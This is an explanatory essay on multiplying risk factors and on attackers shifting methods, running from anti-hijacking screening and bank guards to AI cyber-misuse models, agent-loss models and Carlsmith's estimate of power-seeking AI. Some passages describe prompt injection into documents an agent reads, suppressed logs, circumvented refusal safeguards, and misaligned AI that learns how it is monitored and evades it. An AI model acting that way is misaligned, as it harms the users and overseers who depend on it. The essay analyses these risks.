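American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for the effects in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts each data series from the past values of all the series and can therefore detect one kind of attack rising as another falls.

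After the detectors arrived, hijackings and diplomatic incidents fell, but Enders and Sandler found increases in assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. The methods that increased were therefore substitutes for hijacking, while diplomatic incidents were a complement, meaning that they rise and fall with hijackings.

Later assessments support the finding that the detectors reduced hijackings. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works against crime, rates airport screening "Promising" for significantly reducing them. An analyst who counted only hijackings would credit the detectors with the whole reduction. The evidence that terrorists moved to other methods is weaker, because the detectors were introduced only once and other changes in the early 1970s could explain part of the rise in kidnappings.

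Counting attacks can also hide a change in the harm they do. According to an article from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed facilities and attacked people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more human harm. Suppose a safeguard stops ten hijackings that would each have killed 2 people, and the attackers instead carry out five attacks that each kill 5. The number of attacks halves, so half the safeguard's gain is lost by that measure. But deaths rise from 20 to 25, which means that 125% of the gain in lives is lost and the safeguard has increased the death toll.

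### Crime that moves and protection that spreads

Criminologists call effort shifting displacement, and they have many more cases to study. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, such as better locks. They also counted the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls at places or times that the measure did not cover. A police guide, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, breaks down their results:

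| What could shift | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The two effects are equally common in the totals only because of the studies of place. In the other 300 examinations, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. Evaluators looked at neighbouring areas far more often than at changes of method, the kind of shift that Enders and Sandler found among terrorists.

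The 26% is also a share of examinations, not of crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each examination contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, so a slight rise nearby counted as much as a large one. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of spatial displacement with the reduction in crime in only 13 of the studies. When crime moved, the amount tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measures were still worthwhile on average. An earlier review by Eck found substantial displacement in three of 33 studies.

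These results are fairly consistent for crime that might move to nearby streets. *The Evidence on Displacement* also describes a British neighbourhood renewal programme with 383 surrounding zones, of which 23% showed diffusion, 2% displacement and the rest neither. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot, where displacement was also uncommon.

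But a study can find only the shifts it measures. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or to crimes that victims seldom report or police seldom detect, such as shoplifting or internet fraud. Even with complete records, a shift can be missed if it is spread thinly. If 100 burglaries prevented in one place were instead committed evenly across 50 districts that normally have 200 a year each, burglaries in each district would rise by 1%, which would be lost in ordinary yearly variation.

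### Guards at Italian banks

*The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2021) measures how much of a defense's gain is lost when attackers shift targets, and does so more directly than most studies. It uses ten years of data on the locations of Italian bank branches, the timing of robberies, and the dates on which branches hired and dismissed guards. Bank robbery is common enough in Italy to allow this, as the average branch faced a 7% chance of an attempt each year. Hiring a guard lowered a branch's chance of robbery by 35% to 40%, but over half of that reduction was offset by additional robberies at nearby branches without guards.

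A bank can use its own robbery records to judge correctly how much a guard helps its own branch, but a city that used the same records to predict the effect on all its banks would overstate the benefit more than twofold. In their 2019 working paper, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni found no displacement to nearby branches that had guards. Their simulations suggest that guards are unlikely to be worth their cost to society in most of Italy, but that requiring them in some dense urban areas might be, since robbers would then have no unguarded branch nearby.

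Banks may hire guards because robberies are rising in the area, so the estimate has to separate the effect of guards from the reasons for hiring them. Detailed timing helps. But the study covers only bank robberies, so if some robbers switched to jewellers or post offices, the true share lost is higher.

The contrast with the crime reviews is large, plausibly because bank robbers have more reason to try again elsewhere than many of the offenders in those reviews did. A bank robber wants a lot of cash quickly and can find it at another branch a few streets away.

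### Payment fraud after chip cards

Payment fraud shows shifts between methods better than street crime does, because European payment companies must report fraud by type. A chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop someone from typing a stolen card number into a website. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) found that remote payments, such as online purchases, made up 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud by value. Fraudsters took 0.091% of the money in remote card payments and 0.007% in face-to-face ones. Counterfeit cards accounted for only about 9% of all card fraud.

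European rules have since required strong customer authentication, meaning at least two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The EBA (2025) considers it effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop. It is less useful when a fraudster tricks customers into sending the money themselves, because the real customer can pass every check. Such manipulation grew from 65% of credit-transfer fraud in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Total credit-transfer fraud also rose by 24%, to €2.5 billion, so losses from manipulation rose by about 40% while other credit-transfer fraud fell by about 8%.

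Fraud is also more common where the protection ends. According to the EBA and ECB, the fraud rate on card payments was about 17 times the domestic rate when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication rules may not apply.

This evidence is consistent with fraudsters avoiding strong defences, but we cannot tell from it what share of the gain was lost. The figures start in 2022, long after chip cards became common in Europe, and the growth of online shopping would have increased online fraud even if no counterfeiter had switched to it. Total fraud stayed near 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024. Fraudsters may have replaced each blocked method with another, or unrelated trends may have offset each other.

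A change of method also changes the consequence factor. In 2024, the average fraudulent card payment was €76 and the average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,155, about 28 times as much. Customers also bore a larger share of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, about 85% compared with 38% for card fraud.

### People playing the attacker

Field data rarely show which options an attacker considered, but laboratory games do. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues asked people recruited online to open one of eight gates, three of which had guards. Players could see the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward for finding none and the penalty for finding one, and they earned a cent per point. Between 80 and 91 people played each of 70 versions of the game. On average, 67% did not choose the gate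 with the highest expected payoff.

Many of these departures were small mistakes. In one version, the best gate was worth an average of 6.1 points and half the players chose it. Gates worth 4.9 and 3.9 points attracted 10% and 28%, and only 6% chose a gate worth −2.6. Models of quantal response describe this pattern by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choosing option i) = e^(λUᵢ) / (the sum of e^(λU) over all options)

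U is an option's expected payoff, and λ measures how sensitive people are to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they get closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.55 from an earlier round of games. At that value, people choosing between gates worth 3 points and 1 point would pick the better one 75% of the time. For the version just described, the formula predicts that 49%, 26% and 15% of players will choose the three best gates. The first prediction is almost exactly right, but the other two are in the wrong order, perhaps because the gate worth 3.9 points had a much smaller penalty.

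Over all 70 versions, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions of choices was 0.76 for the best-response model and 0.22 to 0.23 for quantal response. Quantal response better predicts the choices of the group as a whole, but both models predict the same single most likely gate, and that prediction is wrong for 67% of players.

Yang and colleagues tested guard schedules based on quantal response against schedules based on perfect attackers, using seven sets of payoffs. The quantal response schedules did significantly better in six of the seven. In the first set, the schedule for perfect attackers made every gate worth between 1.6 and 1.7 points to the attacker. It relied on attackers choosing the sixth gate, which would have given the defender an average of 2.7 points. Instead, more than a third chose the eighth gate, which had a guard only 7% of the time, and the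 defender's average, calculated from the published choices and payoffs, was −1.6. A schedule based on quantal response averaged about 0.1. Imperfect attackers were therefore worse for this defender than perfect ones would have been.

Quantal response also makes the shift between the two shops partial instead of all-or-nothing. Suppose a successful robbery is worth 10 points and λ is 0.55. After the north shop's improvement, the thief would choose the south shop 81% of the time, and the overall success rate would be 0.617, between the fixed-threat prediction of 0.533 and the best-response figure of 0.667. The thief's shift would therefore undo about 62% of the predicted gain, or about 35% if a robbery were worth only 5 points. This value of λ comes from a game played for cents, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast what a thief would do.

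Real attackers might choose better than people recruited online. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested this with 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. The experts' λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers in the same games. With gates worth 3 points and 1 point, the experts would choose the better one 86% of the time and the online workers 82%. Against the experts, a defence based on a model of human choice still did better than one designed for perfect attackers in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better in 19.

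Nguyen and colleagues also showed that the standard form of quantal response often gets the details of people's choices wrong. In a statistical test on 100 sets of payoffs, its predictions were compatible with people's choices for only 8 sets. A revised version, which replaces expected payoff with a weighted sum of the guard probability, the reward and the penalty, passed the test for 51. With the fitted weights, raising the chance of meeting a guard by ten percentage points deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

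Neither group of players closely resembles a terrorist cell or a fraud ring. Real attackers have more at stake and more time to think, which should bring them closer to a best response. But unlike the players, they can't read the exact probability of meeting a guard off a screen.

### How quickly attackers adapt

Maheshri and Mastrobuoni describe the displacement between Italian banks as immediate. The growth in payer manipulation took a single year, although fraudsters had used the method for longer. Other shifts may be slower, because even a determined offender needs time to find new targets or learn a new skill, and crime may fall in the meantime.

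Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) studied adaptation in *A Game of Thrones* by having the same people play five rounds of a poaching game, each lasting about four days. Nine rangers protected a park of 25 squares. Players saw how likely a ranger was to be in each square and chose where to set a snare. About 38 people completed all five rounds of each experiment. On average, 75% of players who succeeded in one round chose a similar square in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed.

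Defenders who tried to learn from these choices could do badly at first. In one park, patrols based on a model fitted to the first round averaged −5.26 points in the second, while a cautious plan that used no data averaged −0.18. Kar and colleagues attribute such losses to early data that showed how players reacted to only a few levels of protection. Collecting more choices under the same patrols would not have solved this. A model that also accounted for past successes and failures, and relied less on the early data, averaged −0.1.

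### What makes shifting stronger or weaker

Attackers cannot avoid a defence they don't know about. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni compare two studies of car-tracking devices. When thieves could not tell which cars had the devices, thefts fell for cars with and without them. In Mexico, where the devices were visible, thieves stole fewer of the protected cars but appeared to turn to the others. A hidden safeguard can therefore protect people who never bought it, because thieves must treat any car as possibly protected.

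Attackers may also miss an opportunity. Mastrobuoni found that police were 30% less likely to solve a robbery with an arrest when it took place during a shift change, but found no evidence that robbers exploited this. In a site's records, such a gap looks like a weakness nobody attacks. A product estimate based on those records would be accurate until someone noticed the pattern.

How a defence appears can also matter. In *Attacker Deterrence and Perceived Risk in a Stackelberg Security Game*, a defender guarded either one target chosen at random or all targets imperfectly, with the same expected payoffs. People who saw only one arrangement behaved the same under either. When both were available, people preferred the one that guarded every target imperfectly, and differences in perceived risk could not fully explain this.

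Switching also takes effort, and offenders tend to stay near places they know and use skills they already have. A shift is therefore most likely when a similar, poorly protected target is close by. When New York and Los Angeles improved security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell with no sign of an increase in bank or other robberies. Robbing a bank takes more planning and nerve than robbing someone who has just withdrawn cash, whereas Italian bank robbers could move to the next branch using the skills they already had.

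The attacker's goal determines which alternatives are acceptable. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement from career criminals and people funding an addiction than from opportunists, who may stop. After street closures and intensive policing in one London prostitution market, many of the women gave up the trade. People who offend for money can accept any target that pays about as well, while violence that comes from anger often depends on a particular situation. A terrorist group set on attacking one embassy may not move to another building when guards arrive, but it may change its weapon or wait for a better day. An analyst who checks only whether attacks on other buildings have increased would miss either change.

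## Product estimates of AI misuse and of losses from AI agents

Analysts now apply the same kind of product to attacks that involve AI. Most of this section covers two models in which the adversary is a person who either uses an AI system to attack others or attacks an AI system that a company has deployed.

### Four factors for AI-assisted cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the yearly damage from cyber attacks. The lead authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their formula has four factors:

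Yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues apply it to nine scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to the most capable state hackers, who spy on other governments. For each scenario, they estimate the loss at three levels of AI ability: no useful AI, the best systems of autumn 2025, and AI that can reliably complete every task in two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. AI has improved since autumn 2025, so the middle level no longer describes the best systems.

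### Success, step by step

The chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying data out. Each scenario includes only the tactics whose failure would defeat the attack, so there are at most 14 steps. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, given success at the step before and given the AI's benchmark score, B:

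P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

The chain rule conditions the probability of success at step 3 on success at both earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because an attack fails if any step fails. They are right if an attacker can succeed at a step only after succeeding at all earlier steps, since success at step 2 then implies success at step 1.

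The shortcut can go wrong if an expert thinks of the steps as separate tests. In the earlier example with one highly capable attacker in ten, an attacker who has beaten one safeguard beats the next with probability 0.81, and one who has beaten two beats the third with probability 0.90. An analyst who considered only the previous safeguard would use 0.81 for both the second and the third, and would estimate the chance of beating all three at 6.6% instead of 7.3%. With ten safeguards, the estimate would be 1.5%, less than half the true 3.5%. Fixing the type of attacker in each scenario, as Murray and colleagues do, reduces this error.

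An AI system that helps to write malicious software will probably help to hide it too, so the chances of success at different steps tend to rise together. The model captures some of this dependence by making every estimate conditional on the benchmark score, but an error in the score then affects the whole product. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, all the risk models will underestimate the danger.

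Another kind of dependence arises when an expert who gives a high estimate for one factor also gives high estimates for others. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 300 with a 30% chance. If each attacker makes one attempt, multiplying the average answers gives 200 × 20%, or 40 successful attacks. The experts' own products are 10 and 90, which average 50. Murray and colleagues use the second approach. Their simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random and draws all the factors from that expert's answers, which keeps a pessimist's high numbers together but does not measure whether better odds actually attract more attackers.

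### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, in which moderately capable criminals attack a small or medium-sized business with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model required about 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The experts gave their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them.

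The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure only a third of the estimate without AI, and may have overlooked that estimate.

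In the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 11 times too low. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total losses than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times larger. There is no record of real losses to show which group was closer.

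The AI of autumn 2025 raised estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and losses from phishing by amateurs rose the most. It lowered them in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools of that time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Estimated losses were generally higher still with AI that could complete both benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases across all the scenarios.

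Part of this fall probably comes from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues found that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. For quantities, the model uses a distribution with this average:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a factor's lowest value is 0, its most likely value 10 and its highest 100, its average is about 23. If the range narrows to between 5 and 15, the average falls by more than half, to 10, although the most likely value is the same. This is one good reason for Murray and colleagues' advice against using their exact figures for decisions.

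### Routes, defenders and newcomers

The model leaves out several ways attackers and defenders could respond to each other. It allows for alternative techniques within a step, but each scenario has only one overall route. It also treats the scenarios separately, so it does not account for criminals who give up on large companies and attack small ones instead.

Murray and colleagues mention that the ransomware group Cl0p, known for both locking its victims' files and stealing copies so that it could demand money twice, now increasingly just steals the files. Suppose a new safeguard made it impossible to lock files. In a scenario that treats locking as a necessary step, the estimated chance of success would fall to zero, but a group like Cl0p could still steal the files and threaten to publish them.

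The model also holds defences fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, which is plausible over a year or so. But holding defences fixed makes the forecasts harder to check. The method paper suggests that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses do not rise, this would be significant evidence against the model. The evidence would be much weaker if companies had improved their defences, because the forecast was for companies with unchanged defences.

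Finally, Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt attacks as the odds of success improve, but they acknowledge that they don't measure this relationship. They do ask experts estimating the number of attackers to consider how many less skilled people AI would entice, so the estimates can include newcomers attracted by better AI. However, the estimates don't account for attackers deterred by a better defence, because the estimated number of attackers depends only on the benchmark score.

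### Forecasts and the value of a safeguard

These omissions matter less for a forecast that assumes defences stay fixed. The experts can estimate all four factors for the same world, in which attackers have already chosen their targets and methods based on today's defences. The chain rule then justifies multiplying the factors. The forecast may still be badly wrong, because the experts are guessing about AI systems that nobody has yet used in an attack, but holding defences fixed is not a mistake when the question assumes it.

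The method paper also proposes using the models to decide where to put limited defensive resources. For this purpose, the product has the same weakness as the earlier TVC estimate for a site that added barriers. An analyst who halves the chance of success and leaves the other factors alone will predict half the loss, even if the safeguard makes some attackers give up or AI has made attempts so easy that every attacker makes twice as many.

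The part of the model that deals with steps is more reliable for this purpose. In the earlier example of a door and a safe, a thief who shifted effort to the improved door gained very little because he still had to open the safe. Similarly, attackers who must complete every step of a route cannot recover much by shifting effort between steps, provided they were already dividing it well. The model is therefore more useful for comparing safeguards along one unavoidable route than for estimating how much money each would save. Even the comparison fails if attackers can skip a step, as Cl0p did.

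An analyst could value a safeguard properly by asking the experts to estimate all four factors again with the safeguard in place. That would be expensive, since one risk model can already take experts up to a month of part-time work. Simulated experts are much cheaper, but their estimates differed most from the human experts' on quantities such as the number of attackers and the number of attempts, which are the factors most likely to change when attackers respond.

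A similar problem affects safeguards built into AI systems, such as training a model to refuse to help with hacking. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can already get around these safeguards, but suggest that analysts could later multiply the estimate by the chance that an attacker does so. This would be valid only if the chance of a successful attack were estimated for attackers who had got around the safeguards. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled, gets around the safeguards 90% of the time and then succeeds in half of attacks. The others get around them 10% of the time and then succeed in 2% of attacks. Multiplying the averages for all attackers gives 18% × 6.8%, or 1.2%. The true rate is 4.7%, because skilled attackers make up half of those who get through but only a tenth of all attackers. Safeguard failure rates measured against a fixed set of attacks also tend to be too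 low for attackers who adapt. An attacker who cannot get past one company's safeguards may also turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

### When the AI agent is the target

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as making payments or editing records. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the banks' formula for loan losses to estimate the harm an agent might do. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. They replace the chance of default, the share lost and the exposure with these three factors:

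Expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach, also called the blast radius, is how many accounts, records or dollars the action can affect. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can recover. The share recovered is itself a product, the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the conditional probability of repairing it once detected.

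The chance of a harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before someone reviews its work. If each step has the same small chance h of causing harm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is:

P(harmful action) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h = 0.004, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives a risk of 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24. That is slightly less than double, though they write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk.

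### Wrong-way risk

In finance, wrong-way risk means that a bank's exposure to a trading partner tends to grow just as the partner becomes less able to pay. Nagaraj and Lee use the term for the tendency of all three factors in their formula to worsen together, usually because of an attack. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, which makes harmful actions more likely. The attacker might also suppress the activity logs, so that staff notice the damage too late to reverse it, and might gain permissions that let the agent reach more accounts.

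Their simulation represents a company whose agents handle customer requests, with 12 steps in each session at which an agent could do harm. The settings for financial losses are:

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of harm at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of harm in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the loss not recovered | 15% | 75% |
| Reach, compared with an ordinary session | 1 | 2.5 |

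The chances for 12 steps follow from the formula. Multiplying the last three rows gives an expected harm about 240 times as high during an attack as otherwise. In the simulation, 3% of sessions come under attack, so the three factors average 7.3%, 16.8% and 1.045 across all sessions, and the product of these averages is 0.013. Multiplying the factors within each kind of session before averaging gives the true average harm, 0.058, which is 4.5 times as high.

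The full simulation has 500,000 sessions, with random loss sizes and some large, irreversible payments. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775, about 2.1 times as high. Only one session in a thousand loses more than $373,084 (the 99.9% quantile), which is 210 times the true expected loss. Those sessions must account for at least $373 of the $1,775. Attacks occurred in only 3% of sessions but triggered 98% of the worst 1%.

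The simulation shows how separate averages for each factor can hide a rare condition that makes all the factors worse. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these settings for illustration, so the results don't measure the risk from a real agent, and 2.1 is not an estimate of how far real analysts go wrong. The size of the error depends on how common attacks are. In the hand calculation above, if attacks affected 0.3% of sessions instead of 3%, multiplying the averages would give a figure too low by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.5.

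The remedy, which Littlewood and Strigini recommended for intrusion detectors, is to multiply the factors separately for ordinary sessions and for attacks. This works only while the proportion of attacks stays the same. In the simulation, attacks are a common cause, but their proportion is fixed at 3%, so the attackers do not adapt. Real attackers might attack more often if a company gave its agents access to larger accounts. Nagaraj and Lee recognise that adversaries work to make past estimates of harmful actions obsolete, and a later chapter treats the attacker as a player who makes choices.

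They also tested a set of safeguards that kept losses within chosen limits under the original settings. Doubling the rate of attacks broke only some of the limits. Moderately increasing all the main attack settings together broke every limit, with harm reaching 1.5 to 2.3 times the permitted level. Increases that look tolerable separately can multiply into a large one. If four factors each rise by 25%, for example, their product rises by 144%. An analyst who tests worsening one factor at a time can therefore miss the most dangerous attack, especially as a single attacker can worsen several at once.

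Dependence between agents adds to the problem. In the simulation, a company with one agent would need a reserve of $2,245 to cover recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. With 256 independent agents, it would need only $153 per agent, because good and bad results would largely cancel out. If all 256 used the same AI model, it would need $782 per agent, because one attack method could work on many of them. Adding up the agents' expected losses would still give the right total, but a company that assumed independence would reserve about a fifth of what it needed.

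### How other 2026 models treat dependence

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Murray and others from SaferAI, drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They write that most current models treat their parameters as independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". Accounting for correlations is difficult partly because there are so many possible ones. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45. Estimating the correlations also adds more uncertain numbers, which may do more harm than leaving the correlations out.

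*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has another product model. For each of several pathways, it multiplies the volume of attacks, their chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product without AI. It then adds up the differences. In the basic version, AI increases the volume and, on some pathways, the chance of success, but the harm per success stays the same. This estimate would be too low if AI also helped attackers choose richer victims. For instance, if all three factors doubled, the loss would be eight times as high, but the basic version would give four times. A more general version lets the harm change too.

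Adding the parts instead of multiplying them doesn't remove the problem. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide an AI system's risk into amounts due to its data, hardware and models, then add these amounts and update them as they observe the system. They state that this doesn't mean the three are causally independent, and that they assign any interactions to one part or another. That may be good enough for monitoring the total. But suppose 10 units of risk exist only when the data is corrupted and the model is faulty, and the analyst assigns 5 units to each. Cleaning the data would remove all 10 units, not just the 5 assigned to it.

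*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The SaferAI model is a simple Bayesian network. In a fuller one, an arrow could run from a company's defences to the number of attackers, so that a new safeguard would change both that number and the attackers' chance of success. Someone would still have to supply the probabilities, and an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts could represent such reactions over a series of time periods, but this would require many more parameters.

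Murray and colleagues describe a different approach, in which Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) identify the most expensive steps of an attack and measure how much AI reduces their cost. Costs help predict how attackers will adapt, because attackers can compare them when choosing a method, as in Schneier's example of the safe. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities because probabilities combine more easily and apply to more kinds of risk.

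Jackson and colleagues suggest that deciding whether an AI system is too risky and deciding which safeguards to buy may need different models. They would also compare several imperfect models, and they consider it a good sign if the models rank the safeguards in the same order, even when their loss estimates differ. This agreement would be more convincing if at least one model let attackers change their plans. Otherwise, all the models could rank highly a safeguard that attackers would easily avoid.

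## Product estimates of risk from a misaligned AI system

In models of AI misuse, the attacker is a person and the AI system is the tool or the target. Analysts have also multiplied probabilities to estimate the danger from a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system could be the adaptive adversary, because it might learn how people test and monitor it and choose its actions accordingly. A catastrophe of this kind has never happened, so analysts base these probabilities on argument and judgement, with no loss records to check them against.

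### Six premises and a 5% estimate

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance that "APS" systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Such a catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's prospects, for instance by causing extinction. APS systems have advanced capabilities, meaning they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make plans and have strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would let them do.

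| Premise (each given all the ones above it) | Probability |
|---|---:|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
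| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The premises' probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. Multiplying only the first four gives a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage. Carlsmith called the 5% estimate unstable, gave a range from 0.1% to 40%, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises.

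Because each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises, the chain rule justifies multiplying them without assuming independence. It is unclear whether people can estimate these conditional probabilities correctly. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary that Stephen McAleese helped edit, Carlsmith raised the total estimate to more than 10% a year later. Doubling the probability of a single premise would be enough to do this, such as raising the probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 80%.

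### Long chains and low answers

Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, puts the probability at 77%. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, disagrees with Carlsmith on many substantive points, including how soon dangerous systems will arrive. He also objects to Carlsmith's method, which he thinks tends to give answers that are much too low.

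The objection concerns the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks a claim into stages, gives each a moderate probability to avoid seeming overconfident, and ends up with a tiny product. At 50% per stage, three stages give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith states the argument in both three-premise and six-premise versions, and the 5% estimate falls between these two products, so Soares suspects that the number of premises largely determined it. In principle the number should make no difference, because the individual probabilities should rise as premises are added. If all the premises were equally likely, a 5% total would need 37% for each of three premises, 61% for each of six, or 78% for each of twelve.

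People may fail to raise the probabilities of later premises enough when a hidden factor affects every premise. Suppose a forecaster sees even odds between two kinds of world. In one, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and in the other each has a 10% chance. Each premise on its own then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is 26.6%. If the first premise is true, the forecaster is probably in the first kind of world, so the second premise has a probability of 82%, the third 89%, and the rest about 90%. A forecaster who raises the later premises only to 70% gets 8.4%, less than a third of the correct answer.

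Soares blames this kind of error for Nate Silver's stage-by-stage forecast that Donald Trump was unlikely to win the Republican nomination. If Trump got through the first stages, whatever had carried him that far would probably help in the later ones. Soares also found the effect in his own estimates for two versions of Carlsmith's argument, which describe nearly the same outcome. His answers to the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, but his quick answers to the six-premise version multiply to 69%.

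In replies that appear alongside the comments, Carlsmith defends long chains for claims that really do have many unlikely parts. Multiplying is the way to see, for example, how tiny the chance is that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Where a hidden factor affects several stages, Carlsmith would make it a separate premise, such as "Trump is a really effective campaigner". He also thinks the AI argument needs at least two or three separate claims, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail at it.

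Some of these claims have little in common. How hard it is to align an AI system has no obvious connection with when such systems arrive or how well governments respond. The links Carlsmith could see between such claims were mostly between people's beliefs about them. For instance, if MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proved right about one premise, an observer would have more reason to trust him about the others. This is a good answer to the objection that six premises must be too many, but it does not show that people adjust enough for the links that do exist. Carlsmith was considering a stronger link between the fourth and fifth premises.

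Survival may also need several things to go right. Soares gives an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that this figure depends on all three being necessary. If people still had a 30% chance of surviving when one or more was missing, the total would be about 46%.

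Carlsmith's premises for catastrophe are less open to that objection, because almost any AI takeover scenario includes a trillion dollars in damage and a loss of human power. The premises can still leave out some routes, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. If such routes made up half of the risk, the true total would be twice the product. Carlsmith doubted that their share was close to that large.

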